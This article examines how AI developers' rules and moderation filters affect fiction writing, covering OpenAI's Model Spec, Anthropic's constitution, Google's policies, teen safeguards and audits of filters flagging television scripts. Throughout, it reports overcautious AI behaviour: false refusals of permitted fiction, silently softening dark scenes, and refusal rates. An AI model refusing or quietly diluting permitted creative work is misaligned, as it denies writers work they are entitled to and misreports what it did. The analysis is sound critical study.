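# Value alignment in creative work: when generative AI conflicts with what artists and writers want

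## What value alignment means in creative work

Generative AI models produce text, images, music or video in response to a written request, called a prompt. Novelists, comedians and illustrators use them to draft scenes, try out variations and sketch ideas. The companies that build the models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train and restrict them so that the results will be acceptable to very large numbers of people. This is part of value alignment, the wider field of making a model's behaviour fit a chosen set of human values. Artists and writers often want things most people would not ask for, such as a cruel villain, an offensive joke or an ugly picture. Some also want the models to leave their style alone.

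The technical part of value alignment is building chosen values into a system so that it acts on them reliably, and the normative part is choosing those values. Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), sets out six things a system could follow: a person's literal instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, or a set of moral values. For a writer, these can easily conflict. If a poet asks for something bleak and means it, a system built around the poet's interests might still steer towards comfort, and one built around a society's moral values might object to the subject. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) defines alignment as supporting several competing human values that shift over time and depend heavily on context.

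### Why a story is a hard case

In *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel doubt that any single standard suits everything a model produces. Anyone can check a chatbot's claim that it is raining in London, but, as they point out, little of ordinary speech works that way. A promise is good if the speaker keeps it, and advice is good if it serves an end the listener has reason to pursue. They also consider how the purpose of conversation differs between settings. Scientific talk needs accuracy and evidence, while public political talk needs civility because people who disagree still have to cooperate. Storytelling aims at originality, self-expression and aesthetic ideals, and originality often comes from breaking rules that hold elsewhere, so a narrator may lie and a character in a private draft need not be civil.

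Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think there should be limits on what models produce in creative work. Their example is *AI Dungeon*, an online adventure game in which a model writes each step of the player's story. A monitoring system found that the game, prompted by its players, sometimes produced sexual encounters involving children. They also worry about general-purpose chatbots, where nothing separates fiction from other text, and about people who use creativity as a pretext. They admit that satire is hard to fit into their scheme because it is both political speech and art, and violates norms on purpose.

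Clarity is another virtue that may not suit fiction. The philosopher Paul Grice counted avoiding obscurity and ambiguity among the conventions of cooperative conversation, and an assistant that answers tax questions should follow them. But literary theorists have long held that creative writing needs uncertainty. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) partly attributes the difference in its title to training large language models (LLMs) to give clear, helpful answers, which closes gaps that readers would otherwise help to fill.

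### Helpful, honest and harmless

AI assistants are usually meant to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic defined alignment this way in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) because the words were simple and memorable and seemed to cover most of what people want. A helpful assistant clearly attempts the task, as concisely and efficiently as possible. An honest one, at a minimum, gives accurate information with the right degree of confidence. A harmless one, among other things, avoids being offensive or discriminatory, even through subtext, and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb.

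This would be odd advice for a novelist. Efficiency is rarely the point of a novel, its sentences are not meant as accurate information, and much of its menace is in the subtext. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024), a study of professional comedians who tried writing with chatbots, notes that Askell and colleagues did not discuss creative uses, where people may not want honesty or may define harm differently. Askell and colleagues did say that what counts as harm varies between people and cultures, and with who is using the assistant, when and where. They left responsibility for defining it to whoever deploys the system.

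Developers have since dealt with the honesty problem fairly cleanly. Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, applies the honesty rules only to sincere assertions, meaning first-person claims that something is true. Lines written for a role are performative, so a model that writes a lying character is not being dishonest. Harm has no equally neat solution. Askell and Carlsmith accept that fiction about abuse, crime or torture can have great value, and want the model to weigh that value against the chance that someone is using the fiction as a "shield".

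### Whose wishes can conflict

It is easy to picture alignment as a matter between one person and one machine. Gabriel and Keeling, in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), replace that picture with a relation among four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. They call a system misaligned when it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. A system that lets its user harm other people fails this test, and so does one that unduly limits the user's freedom for the sake of a collective goal. Creative work needs a finer division. "Society" includes readers who want the dark book as well as people whom the book could injure, and some of the creators with most at stake never touch the model. Leaving out the assistant itself, the parties are these:

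- The developer, who trains the model and has a business to protect. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* lists keeping the company's "license to operate" among its objectives, next to meeting users' needs and preventing serious harm, and concedes that these can conflict.
- The company deploying the model, which builds a product on it (a story app for children, say, or a tool for screenwriters) and can narrow what the model does there.
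- The creator using the model, who wants a particular piece of work.
- The creator whose work the model learned from, who may want payment, credit, or no imitation at all.
- The audience, who will read or watch the result and have usually chosen to. People at a late-night comedy show expect material that would be out of place in an office.
- Third parties who could suffer harm without having any part in the work, such as a real person whom a story defames.

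One person can hold several of these positions. A novelist may use a model that learned from her own books.

### Where values enter a model

Developers make most of the decisions that shape creative output well before anyone types a prompt, starting with the choice of training data. They gather an enormous quantity of text, filter it, and train a model to predict what comes next. The models that Askell and colleagues studied learned from 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from filtered web pages and internet books. The result is a base model, which can only predict text. Filtering affects the range of writing the model can continue, and an author's style also enters the model at this stage, with or without the author's permission.

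The next step is instruction tuning, in which the developer shows the base model examples of requests with good answers and trains it to produce similar answers. A model can learn more from examples than their content. In an experiment that used a long prompt in place of tuning, Askell and colleagues gave their models 14 invented conversations with an assistant, about 4,600 words in all. The assistant never turned down a dangerous request in these conversations, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. They seem to have picked up the assistant's whole personality from a few samples of its conversation.

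Preference training then tunes the model towards outputs that people like. Human raters compare two answers and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices and can then score any new output. The developer adjusts the main model so that its outputs score higher. The mathematics of this step helps to explain why so much model prose sounds alike. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The training therefore reflected both the developer's aim and the workers' taste.

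Developers of image generators use reward models too. The makers of one such model, HPSv3, kept only the pairs of images in their data on which confidence in the raters' agreement passed 95 per cent. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that this discards the disagreements, where unusual tastes would have appeared.

Behaviour rules are a developer's published account of what its model should and should not produce. Anthropic has a constitution, which it uses in training. OpenAI has the Model Spec, which sets out a chain of command for settling conflicts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. A moderation filter is a classifier, separate from the model, that checks a prompt or an output and can flag or block it. It can therefore withhold a scene that the model was able to write.

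It is hard to tell from the finished text which training stage had which effect. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) found that models portrayed immoral characters less faithfully than moral ones, and that alignment training after the instruction-tuning stage widened the gap substantially by suppressing words that an immoral portrayal needs. That makes preference training a more likely cause than instruction tuning, but the study sorted characters only into moral and immoral, so the result may not hold for antiheroes.

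### One request, five outcomes

Suppose a novelist asks a model for a monologue by a murderer who regrets nothing. She wants it flat and repetitive, in the style of a living author she names.

A model may refuse to write a scene that its developer's rules allow. This is a false refusal, and Askell and Carlsmith list refusing to engage with fiction among the habits they want Claude to avoid.

The model may also write the monologue but give the murderer a flicker of remorse. This is softening, in which the model reduces the work's anger, darkness or offence without being asked. It is harder to spot than a refusal because the writer may conclude that the model is not very good. Askell and Carlsmith object to this too. They want Claude to make it clear when it is holding back, even if it doesn't give its reasons.

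A model may also keep the murderer unrepentant but write a generic character. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. They gave each model a character profile and a scene, and told it to perform as an expert actor. Average fidelity to the character was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists, and very little between egoists and villains. The models did worst with traits such as deceit and manipulation, and often replaced subtle malevolence with crude aggression, as they probably would with the novelist's murderer. Yi and colleagues tested models from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current ones.

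In a fourth outcome, the model keeps the content but changes the style. A writer asks for flat, repetitive prose and gets graceful rhythms and a closing image. Illustrators have the same problem with anti-aesthetic requests, in which they deliberately ask for an image that breaks common standards of beauty through blur, harsh colour or distress. They get a pretty image instead.

Finally, the model may do exactly as she asks and imitate the living author convincingly. She is satisfied, but the author objects. Making models follow users' instructions more closely would help with the other four outcomes but make this one worse, so a policy of "give creators what they want" leaves much unresolved.

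### How tests decide what the creator wanted

A researcher needs a standard of success to show that a model failed a creator. Studies of creative work use the explicit request, the judgement of professionals, or published works that audiences already accept.

The explicit request is the easiest to check. Yi and colleagues treated the character profile as the request and had language models read each performance, list every departure from the profile and rate its severity from 1 to 5. The score was

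$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where *D* is the sum of the deductions, *D<sub>m</sub>* the largest single one, and *T* the number of turns the character speaks, a small bonus to offset the extra chances for error in a longer dialogue. Nothing in the formula rewards good writing. A performance that never contradicts the profile loses no points, however dull it is. The raters are also a worry, since they are themselves language models and may share the blind spots of the models they grade. (Human checks can ease that worry: Guo and colleagues compared their AI judge with human raters and found strong agreement, 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect.) And a request is always incomplete. Gabriel recalls King Midas, who got precisely what he asked for. The novelist who types "unrepentant" has a great deal more in mind than she has typed.

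Professionals can judge things nobody wrote down, such as whether a joke would work in a particular room. But the results depend on which professionals are chosen. Mirowski and colleagues recruited only comedians who already used AI, and they say this probably biased the results, perhaps in the tools' favour. Professionals also disagree with one another. Drawing on earlier studies, *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) treats such disagreement as inherent to creative evaluation, not as noise.

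Some studies have ranked AI fiction above human fiction and others below it. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) found that differences between readers explained much of this conflict. It pooled five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 critics, students and lay readers, measured 17 features of the texts, such as coherence and sentence length, and worked out which features each reader favoured. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) likewise found that verdicts on very short stories varied with the judges' expertise and reading habits. A panel's average score may therefore not match the taste of anyone on it. Even when all the judges agree, the novelist might want something they dislike.

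Using published works as the standard avoids the need for a panel. Guo and colleagues scored about 10,000 paintings with the reward model HPSv3, and the average was 5.86. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23, while typical polished AI images score between about 10 and 15. This is good evidence that the model measures something narrower than artistic worth. However, accepted art is a conservative standard for new work. Guo and colleagues point out that Fauvist, Expressionist and abstract art were all rejected at first, so a test based on the accepted pictures of the day would have marked them down. Acceptance also depends on who is speaking. A comedian can use a slur that belongs to their own community and answer to the audience for it, but Mirowski and colleagues doubt that people would accept the same word from a model. The many murderers' monologues in print show that readers will accept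 one, but not whether the novelist wanted hers to resemble any of them.

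## Company rules for violence, sex and other sensitive material in fiction

Whether a novelist can get a model to write her murderer's monologue depends first on what the developer allows. Developers usually set rules about whose instructions count, what is off limits for everyone and what depends on the setting, rather than listing permitted plots. The model then has to apply these rules to each request. OpenAI's Model Spec is the easiest to follow step by step because OpenAI ranks the rules in it.

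### The order of authority in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published the newest version on 29 October 2026. It now rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The reason given in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* is that models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give its levels, from strongest to weakest:

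- **Root.** These rules come only from the Spec itself, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
- **System.** OpenAI can vary these rules between its products, but neither deploying companies nor users can override them.
- **Developer.** OpenAI uses this word for the company deploying its model.
- **User.** This is the person typing, in this case the novelist.
- **Guideline.** These are weak defaults, which the model can drop when the context suggests that the user wants something else.

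According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an analysis of the February 2025 version, when two instructions from the same level conflict, an explicit one overrides an implicit one and a later one overrides an earlier one. If the makers of a children's story app rule out gore, the model won't include a severed head at a user's request. If they left no instruction about gore, the model follows the user's request, within OpenAI's own limits. A writer who has drafted six chapters in short, flat sentences shouldn't have to ask for the same style in the seventh, because the earlier chapters are reason enough for the model to drop a default about style.

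Two changes in the October 2026 version could help writers. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style so that style can follow users' preferences more closely. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out something the user has overlooked, but the user decides. The passage is about requests in general and uses an angry email as its example. Applied to fiction, it would count against giving a murderer slight remorse when the writer wants none.

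Other parts of the new version could have the opposite effect. OpenAI explains care partly as following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The effect on fiction depends largely on which norms the model applies, since publishing norms allow much sensitive material that office norms do not.

### Prohibited, restricted and sensitive content

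OpenAI sorted disallowed content into three categories in February 2025. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists them among the platform rules, which were then the top level, so users and deploying companies could not override them.

Prohibited content, the narrowest category, covers only sexual content involving minors. OpenAI forbids it for any purpose, including a literary one. It also forbids transforming such content when a user supplies it, for example by translating, summarizing or editing it.

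Restricted content includes hazardous information and sensitive personal data. A fictional setting makes little difference here, since dangerous facts are the same facts outside the story. A model may still transform restricted material that the user already has. (A separate limit, on reproducing other creators' work, affects requests for a named author's style.)

Creative context matters most for sensitive content, mainly erotica and extreme gore. Under the February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model should not produce such content by default but may do so in contexts that make it appropriate, which can include creative work. The model may also transform sensitive material that a user provides, so a horror writer can ask for help tightening her own gory chapter even where the model might not write one from scratch.

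The creative exception evidently does not cover all fiction. In a worked example in the same version, the model declines to write an explicit sex story set on a train and offers romantic tension instead. OpenAI seems to distinguish between a work that contains sex and a text whose main purpose is to arouse, but the two are very hard to tell apart from a one-sentence prompt.

These categories are nearly two years old, and OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since, but they are probably still a fair guide. Mowshowitz found the absolute prohibitions, or red lines, unchanged in October 2026 and called the new Spec "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. He did notice that OpenAI's explanation of the root level now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on not exposing private information or breaking the law. For fiction, that could matter most when a character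 is a thinly disguised real person.

### Two borderline requests

Suppose a writer working on a war novel asks ChatGPT to write a scene of a village massacre, narrated by a soldier who took part, with the wounds described in detail.

The massacre scene has no sexual content involving minors and needs no hazardous information, so the first two categories don't apply. Its close description of wounds may well be extreme gore, which makes the scene sensitive, so the model has to decide whether the context makes it appropriate. A chapter in a war novel is a very clear creative context. The model should next check whether the deploying company has excluded graphic violence, as a homework app might, and whether there are signs that the user is under 18. If neither applies, it should write the scene.

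The model should also write the massacre the writer asked for. Under the October 2026 guidance on context, a model can use what it remembers about a person but should not let that override the details of a request. The model would be wrong to tone down the wounds because the writer once mentioned that she dislikes violent films. But if she had typed only "describe a massacre in as much detail as possible", without mentioning a novel, the model would have far less context and might reasonably ask what the passage was for.

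The second writer's narrator is a woman in her forties who was sexually abused by a relative when she was a child. He wants the chapter in which she remembers the abuse.

The model may not write or edit a sexual depiction of the child, whatever the book's merit and even if the writer is drawing on his own life. But OpenAI lets its models discuss abuse in a factual, non-graphic way, so declining the whole chapter would be a false refusal. The model can write the girl's dread when she sees the relative's car outside, the family's silence at dinner, or the confrontation thirty years later.

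Some serious novels go further than this, so the rule has a drawback for literature, which OpenAI accepts. A rule without exceptions is also easier to apply, because it doesn't require judging anybody's sincerity or talent.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "appropriate". More worked examples would help, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. An erotic novel with literary ambitions would be a better test than the war novel, which is fairly easy.

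### Anthropic's and Google's rules for fiction

Anthropic relies more on judgement. In Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith describe three parties whose instructions Claude should take into account: Anthropic, the operator (a company deploying the model) and the user. Each usually gets more trust than the next, though the order isn't strict. Operators can change many of Claude's defaults, and the constitution gives the example of an operator asking for depictions of violence in fiction. Claude should still notice signs that such a scene would be inappropriate, such as a user who appears to be a child.

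When that doesn't settle the matter, Askell and Carlsmith list factors Claude should consider in weighing a story's value against its risks, including the likelihood and severity of harm, the number of people affected, and whether the information is freely available. They also suggest imagining the same message sent by many different people, so that Claude's answer works as a policy for all of them. Many people might ask for the massacre scene, but very few could use it to hurt anyone. A few absolute limits, including one on child sexual abuse material, apply whatever the story's value. The constitution covers only Anthropic's "mainline, general-access Claude models", so a specialised model may follow other rules.

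Google's *Policy guidelines* for its Gemini app rule out "pornography or erotic content" and depictions of rape, sexual assault or sexual abuse. Google qualifies this list with "Of course, context matters" and includes artistic uses among the factors it considers. The guidelines also rule out gratuitous violence, whether real or fictional. Google admits that making Gemini follow them is "tricky" because people use it in so many ways.

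A second Google document, the *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, bars users from making sexually explicit content with Google's models, such as content created "for the purpose of pornography or sexual gratification". The policy says Google "may make exceptions" on artistic grounds, but Google decides when to make them, and a writer has no way to claim one in advance.

All three companies' written rules would therefore allow a war novel to be violent, but none leaves the decision entirely to the writer. They differ in how predictable the outcome is. OpenAI's ranking makes it fairly easy to work out who prevails in a conflict. Anthropic's weighing should handle an unusual book better, but a writer can't easily predict the result. Google's guidelines are probably the hardest to plan around for a novel about sexual violence, because they list the subject as something to avoid and don't define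 the artistic exception.

### ChatGPT's planned adult mode

OpenAI's first Model Spec, in 2024, ruled out material unsuitable for a professional conversation, which could include "erotica, extreme gore, slurs, and unsolicited profanity", as Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* reported. Beside the rule, OpenAI noted that it was exploring whether it could offer such material responsibly "in age-appropriate contexts".

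The February 2025 version replaced the workplace standard with the exception for appropriate contexts. OpenAI justified the change on grounds of intellectual freedom, saying people should be able to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. It also said that many users and companies had asked for a "grown-up mode", and that it was looking at ways to offer one while still banning sexual deepfakes.

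In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from that December. He said this was part of a principle of treating "adult users like adults". OpenAI later postponed the launch to early 2026, and in March 2026 news outlets reported that it had shelved the plan.

The situation was roughly the same in September. OpenAI had set no launch date, and its existing restrictions still applied to adults who asked for erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

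The main argument for an adult mode is autonomy. Adults can buy erotic novels and watch violent films, and Altman compared the plan to cinema age ratings. OpenAI's present approach makes adults depend on how the model interprets their purpose. An adult mode would let them state a preference once, and some proposals would also let them set their own limits on several kinds of content. With an adult mode, romance writers would also not have to show that their books are literature, which may not matter to their readers.

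Three objections concern ChatGPT more than erotic writing itself. Minors use ChatGPT, so an adult mode would need a reliable way to keep them out. Age checks can mistake minors for adults and adults for minors. Sexual conversation with a chatbot could also deepen a lonely person's emotional dependence on it.

Scale is part of the age problem. An age-prediction system that wrongly passed only one in twenty minors as adults would still let through 50,000 of every million minors. OpenAI could demand stronger evidence of adulthood, but the system would then treat more adults as children. Checking identity documents would reduce both kinds of error, but an adult might reasonably refuse to give up that much privacy for one chapter.

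Emotional dependence is a stronger objection to a chatbot that plays the user's lover every evening than to a love scene between two invented people in a manuscript. In the same month as Altman's announcement, OpenAI added a root-level section to the Spec called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the model. A writing tool that produced explicit scenes in the third person but did not play the user's partner would avoid much of this risk, although it would not solve the problem of checking users' ages.

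### Rules for users under 18

While its adult mode stalled, OpenAI introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). These add to the safety rules that apply to everyone, and one of them requires the model to refuse "sexualized or violent immersive roleplay".

The word "immersive" matters for young writers. In immersive roleplay, the user takes part in the scene and the model plays opposite them. A sixteen-year-old who wants help with a short story about a haunted slaughterhouse isn't roleplaying, and the wording doesn't obviously forbid that help. But interactive fiction, in which the reader plays the main character, is very close to roleplay, and a cautious model could easily treat the two alike.

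OpenAI went further in August 2026 with ChatGPT for Teens. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reported that it applies to every user under 18 that the company can detect, and that it excludes romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings for the user. It also tightens the limits on violence and on explicit sexual or graphic content. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, takes this as an admission that OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful and chooses not to do so for adults. That criticism is fair for self-harm and emotional manipulation but weaker for fiction, because giving everyone the teenage version would also restrict adults who write about violence, many of them for good reason.

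Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, tested the teenage version of ChatGPT and found that guardrails OpenAI had promised were failing, according to *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). This weakens the case for an adult mode in the near future. If OpenAI can't reliably enforce limits for users it has already identified as teenagers, it will struggle to persuade critics that it can restrict a more permissive mode to adults.

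Askell and Carlsmith note that Anthropic requires users of its own Claude app to be adults. They still want Claude to allow for the possibility that it is talking to a minor, without assuming a user's age on thin evidence.

### Why developers keep limits

The law requires some limits. The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and legislators added it to the EU's AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July.

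The ban mainly targets images of real people, so it changes little for most fiction, such as a novelist's love scene between invented adults. It matters more to a company whose product generates both text and images. An artist who wants nude figures and a person who wants to humiliate a classmate may use the same image tool, so the developer needs some way to tell them apart.

Child protection also gives developers reasons to act before the law requires it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new tool for detecting abuse material, resources for other companies and support for investigators. Few writers would object to the aim, but books like the survivor's novel are hard cases because a detector may find words associated with abuse in a passage that condemns it.

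AI companies also face pressure from lawsuits. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their complaints include that it encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company says it has strong protections for different ages.

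These are allegations, mostly about advice and encouragement given to vulnerable people, but they still affect fiction. A company facing such claims has reason to be careful with dark roleplay, because a distressed user may not distinguish a character's words from the chatbot's own. It has much less to lose from frustrating a novelist, who can write the scene herself and is unlikely to sue. So a developer will tend to err towards refusal even if it values creative freedom.

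Developers also share Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's worry about pretexts, since a fictional frame can hide a request for harmful instructions.

The case for limits is strongest when the material can do harm even if everyone understands that it is fiction. Sexual images of a real person injure that person whatever the artist intended, and hazardous information is just as usable when a character recites it. The case for limits is weakest for violence or consensual sex between invented adults in a text requested by an adult. In those cases, the developer is mainly protecting young users who might get past the age check, along with its own reputation.

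### Refusals of what the rules allow

Many users complain that models refuse to write fiction that the published rules permit. On companies' support forums, people writing stories or role-playing describe refusals, sudden changes in what a tool accepts, and finished replies that vanish from the screen. Some of them are probably right that the rules permit what they asked for. Cornelißen quotes OpenAI's concession that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", which OpenAI presents as a target for behaviour.

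Forum posts can't be used to measure how often this happens. People post when something has gone wrong, and nobody there counts the scenes a model wrote without trouble. Readers often can't see the full prompt, so they may be unable to tell a false refusal from a correct one. To measure the rate, researchers have to send a known set of requests and count the results, as some have done with moderation filters.

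Complaints about refusals could also fall without writers getting what they want. In September 2025 OpenAI adopted a new approach to refusals, which it calls safe completion, in which a model gives as much help as it safely can and is open about where it stops. For the survivor's novel this is clearly better than a flat no. But if a model softens a scene without mentioning it, the writer has no refusal to report.

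## Moderation filters that block stories and images

Moderation filters are fairly easy to test because some developers let outside programmers send text directly to a filter and read its scores. Researchers have tested television scripts, film plots and encyclopaedia articles this way, and the filters flagged a good deal of material that broadcasters and editors had accepted.

### How a filter works

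A filter scores a passage or picture in several categories, such as violence, hate and sexual content. Each category has a threshold, and the filter flags the material if any score passes its threshold. The company running the product then chooses whether to ignore the flag, show a warning or block the material.

In late 2023 OpenAI's filter, the moderation endpoint, scored text from 0 to 1 in eleven categories. *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues, 2024) worked out its thresholds by comparing the highest score that passed with the lowest that was flagged. They were about 0.62 for violence, 0.53 for sexual content and 0.42 for harassment. A fight scene scoring 0.61 for violence would therefore pass and one scoring 0.63 would be flagged, though a reader might not notice the difference.

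ChatGPT applied the filter separately to the user's prompt and to the model's answer. The model wrote its whole answer before any notice appeared, so a writer could read a scene as it was generated and then lose it.

### Depicting violence and promoting it

Suppose the novelist's unrepentant murderer says in a monologue that he would kill again. A reader of the book knows what he did, who suffered and how the author portrays him. A filter that receives only the monologue lacks this context, and a real person making a threat could write the same sentences.

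Some of the trouble comes from how moderation categories are defined. OpenAI's documentation, as Mahomed and colleagues reproduce it, defined hate as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes" hatred of a group, but violence as content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". A filter that flags a murder mystery is therefore applying the violence definition correctly. The flag leads to a false refusal only if a product blocks everything labeled as violence.

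Google chose a narrower definition of violent content for ShieldGemma, a filter built on its Gemma models. *ShieldGemma* (2024) defines it as content that is "shocking, sensational, or gratuitous". This should let more fiction through, but it is harder to apply because whether a beheading is gratuitous depends on the rest of the book, which isn't part of the filter's input.

Filters can also flag harmless text because of a single word, as when a student asks how not to "bomb" a test. XSTest, a standard set of test prompts, includes many harmless questions of this kind, and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a new filter still wrongly flagged 4 per cent of them. That is a good result on deliberately tricky questions, but each question is a single sentence with one misleading word, and a chapter of a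 thriller may contain dozens of such words.

### The television audit

Mahomed and colleagues began their audit during the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, in which the use of AI for screenwriting was a major issue. They wanted to know whether ChatGPT could write as well as professionals, but it often refused to write a script, so they instead asked which stories its moderation would allow.

They took 100 popular television shows from a list on IMDb. For the 1,392 episodes in the shows' first seasons, they collected 3,309 synopses, with one to three per episode. Some were a sentence or two long, and others went through an episode scene by scene. The researchers replaced most of the characters' names with labels such as "Character A" so that the models could draw less on what they had learned about the real episodes. GPT-3.5 then wrote two scripts from each synopsis and GPT-4 wrote one. For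 comparison, the researchers found real scripts for 81 of the shows. The filter's scores varied slightly from run to run, so they put each generated script through it 20 times and each real script 60 times.

The filter flagged 69.1 per cent of the real scripts, 18.6 per cent of those by GPT-3.5 and 17.2 per cent of those by GPT-4. It flagged half of the real scripts rated TV-PG, a label that warns only about younger children, and 71 per cent of those rated TV-14. OpenAI's minimum age for users was 13 at the time, so by the standards of American television the filter was flagging material suitable for many of ChatGPT's youngest permitted users.

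Violence was by far the most common reason for a flag. The shows whose GPT-3.5 scripts drew the most flags were *Luke Cage*, *Daredevil*, *Gotham*, *Game of Thrones* and *Arrow*, four superhero series and a violent fantasy. Crime, horror and science fiction also drew significantly more flags than other genres. Animation did too, because it scored high for harassment, which is less surprising given that the sample included *South Park* and *Rick and Morty*.

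Within weeks of the audit, OpenAI replaced the version of the filter that Mahomed and colleagues had tested, and they could no longer run the old one. The exact percentages therefore describe the systems as they were in 2023. The age ratings still show clearly that the filter was stricter than television, a standard many screenwriters would recognise.

### Softer scripts or shorter ones

The gap between 69 and 18 per cent may mean that the models wrote tamer television, but it may also reflect the length of the scripts. The real ones averaged 11,728 words. The models' first attempts averaged about 400, and the best prompt the researchers found raised this only to 576. A longer script has more room for violence, and the comparison does not control for length.

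Length alone could easily have produced the gap between the real scripts and the models' scripts. An average real script contains about 20 stretches of 576 words. If the filter flagged a script whenever any one stretch was violent enough, and the stretches were independent, it would flag 69 per cent of real scripts even if only about 6 per cent of their stretches were that violent. The models' scripts, at roughly one stretch each, were flagged at about three times that 6 per cent rate, so on these assumptions the real scripts were less violent per word. The assumptions are crude, since violent scenes cluster and the filter may treat long texts differently.

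The extra runs may have widened the gap. In a pilot test, Mahomed and colleagues counted a script as flagged if any of its runs produced a flag. If they used the same rule in the main results, each real script had three times as many chances to be flagged.

Other findings from the audit are better evidence of softening. The longest synopses were flagged more often than the scripts GPT-4 wrote from them, so GPT-4 probably left out some of the violence in the request. Some of these synopses may have been longer than the scripts, though, which would weaken this evidence. Real scripts also scored relatively high for sexual content and generated ones relatively low. But the researchers did not check whether the generated scripts followed their synopses. A fairer test would cut the real scripts into pieces of matching length, ask a model to write the same scenes, and have readers compare the two.

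### Flags and refusals

A flag labels text but doesn't necessarily lead to a refusal. In late 2023, ChatGPT could show flagged text with an orange warning or hide it and display a red notice. OpenAI's API returned the text either way. Sorelle Friedler, one of the audit's senior authors, said in Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* (2024) that 69 per cent of the real scripts "wouldn't make it through the content filters". That figure counts every flagged script as blocked, but the filter's output didn't show which ones ChatGPT would have hidden.

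A model can also refuse before it writes anything for the filter to score. The researchers searched GPT-4's 3,309 responses for phrases such as "cannot fulfill" and for the word "copyright", and found 43 matches, about 1.3 per cent. In 34 of those, GPT-4 wrote a script anyway. Given a synopsis of the first episode of *Sex Education*, it apologised that the material might be too explicit and then produced a complete script. The same search found no matches in GPT-3.5's responses.

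A developer can reduce a moderation filter's wrong flags by adjusting its threshold or training a better classifier, without changing the model. Changing the filter won't help if the model itself refuses the request.

### Monitoring filters over time

A single audit can't show whether moderation changes from month to month. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that repeats its tests automatically. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues, from gun policy to religion. Every two weeks the system prompted OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models to repeat each article, and every week it sent the same articles to OpenAI's filter. It recorded the filter's flags separately from the models' refusals.

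Over the summer of 2025 the filter flagged 2.4 per cent of the articles. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent and GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent, while DeepSeek's model refused 2.5 per cent in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese. These figures are much lower than those for television, but encyclopaedia articles are far tamer than scripts, so the difference doesn't show that filters had improved.

Violence accounted for 81.5 per cent of what OpenAI's filter flagged. This included an account of the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter, a report on human rights in Turkmenistan, and many descriptions of police dramas. OpenAI had said that neutral depictions of violence in context were acceptable, but its filter was still flagging plot summaries two years after the television audit.

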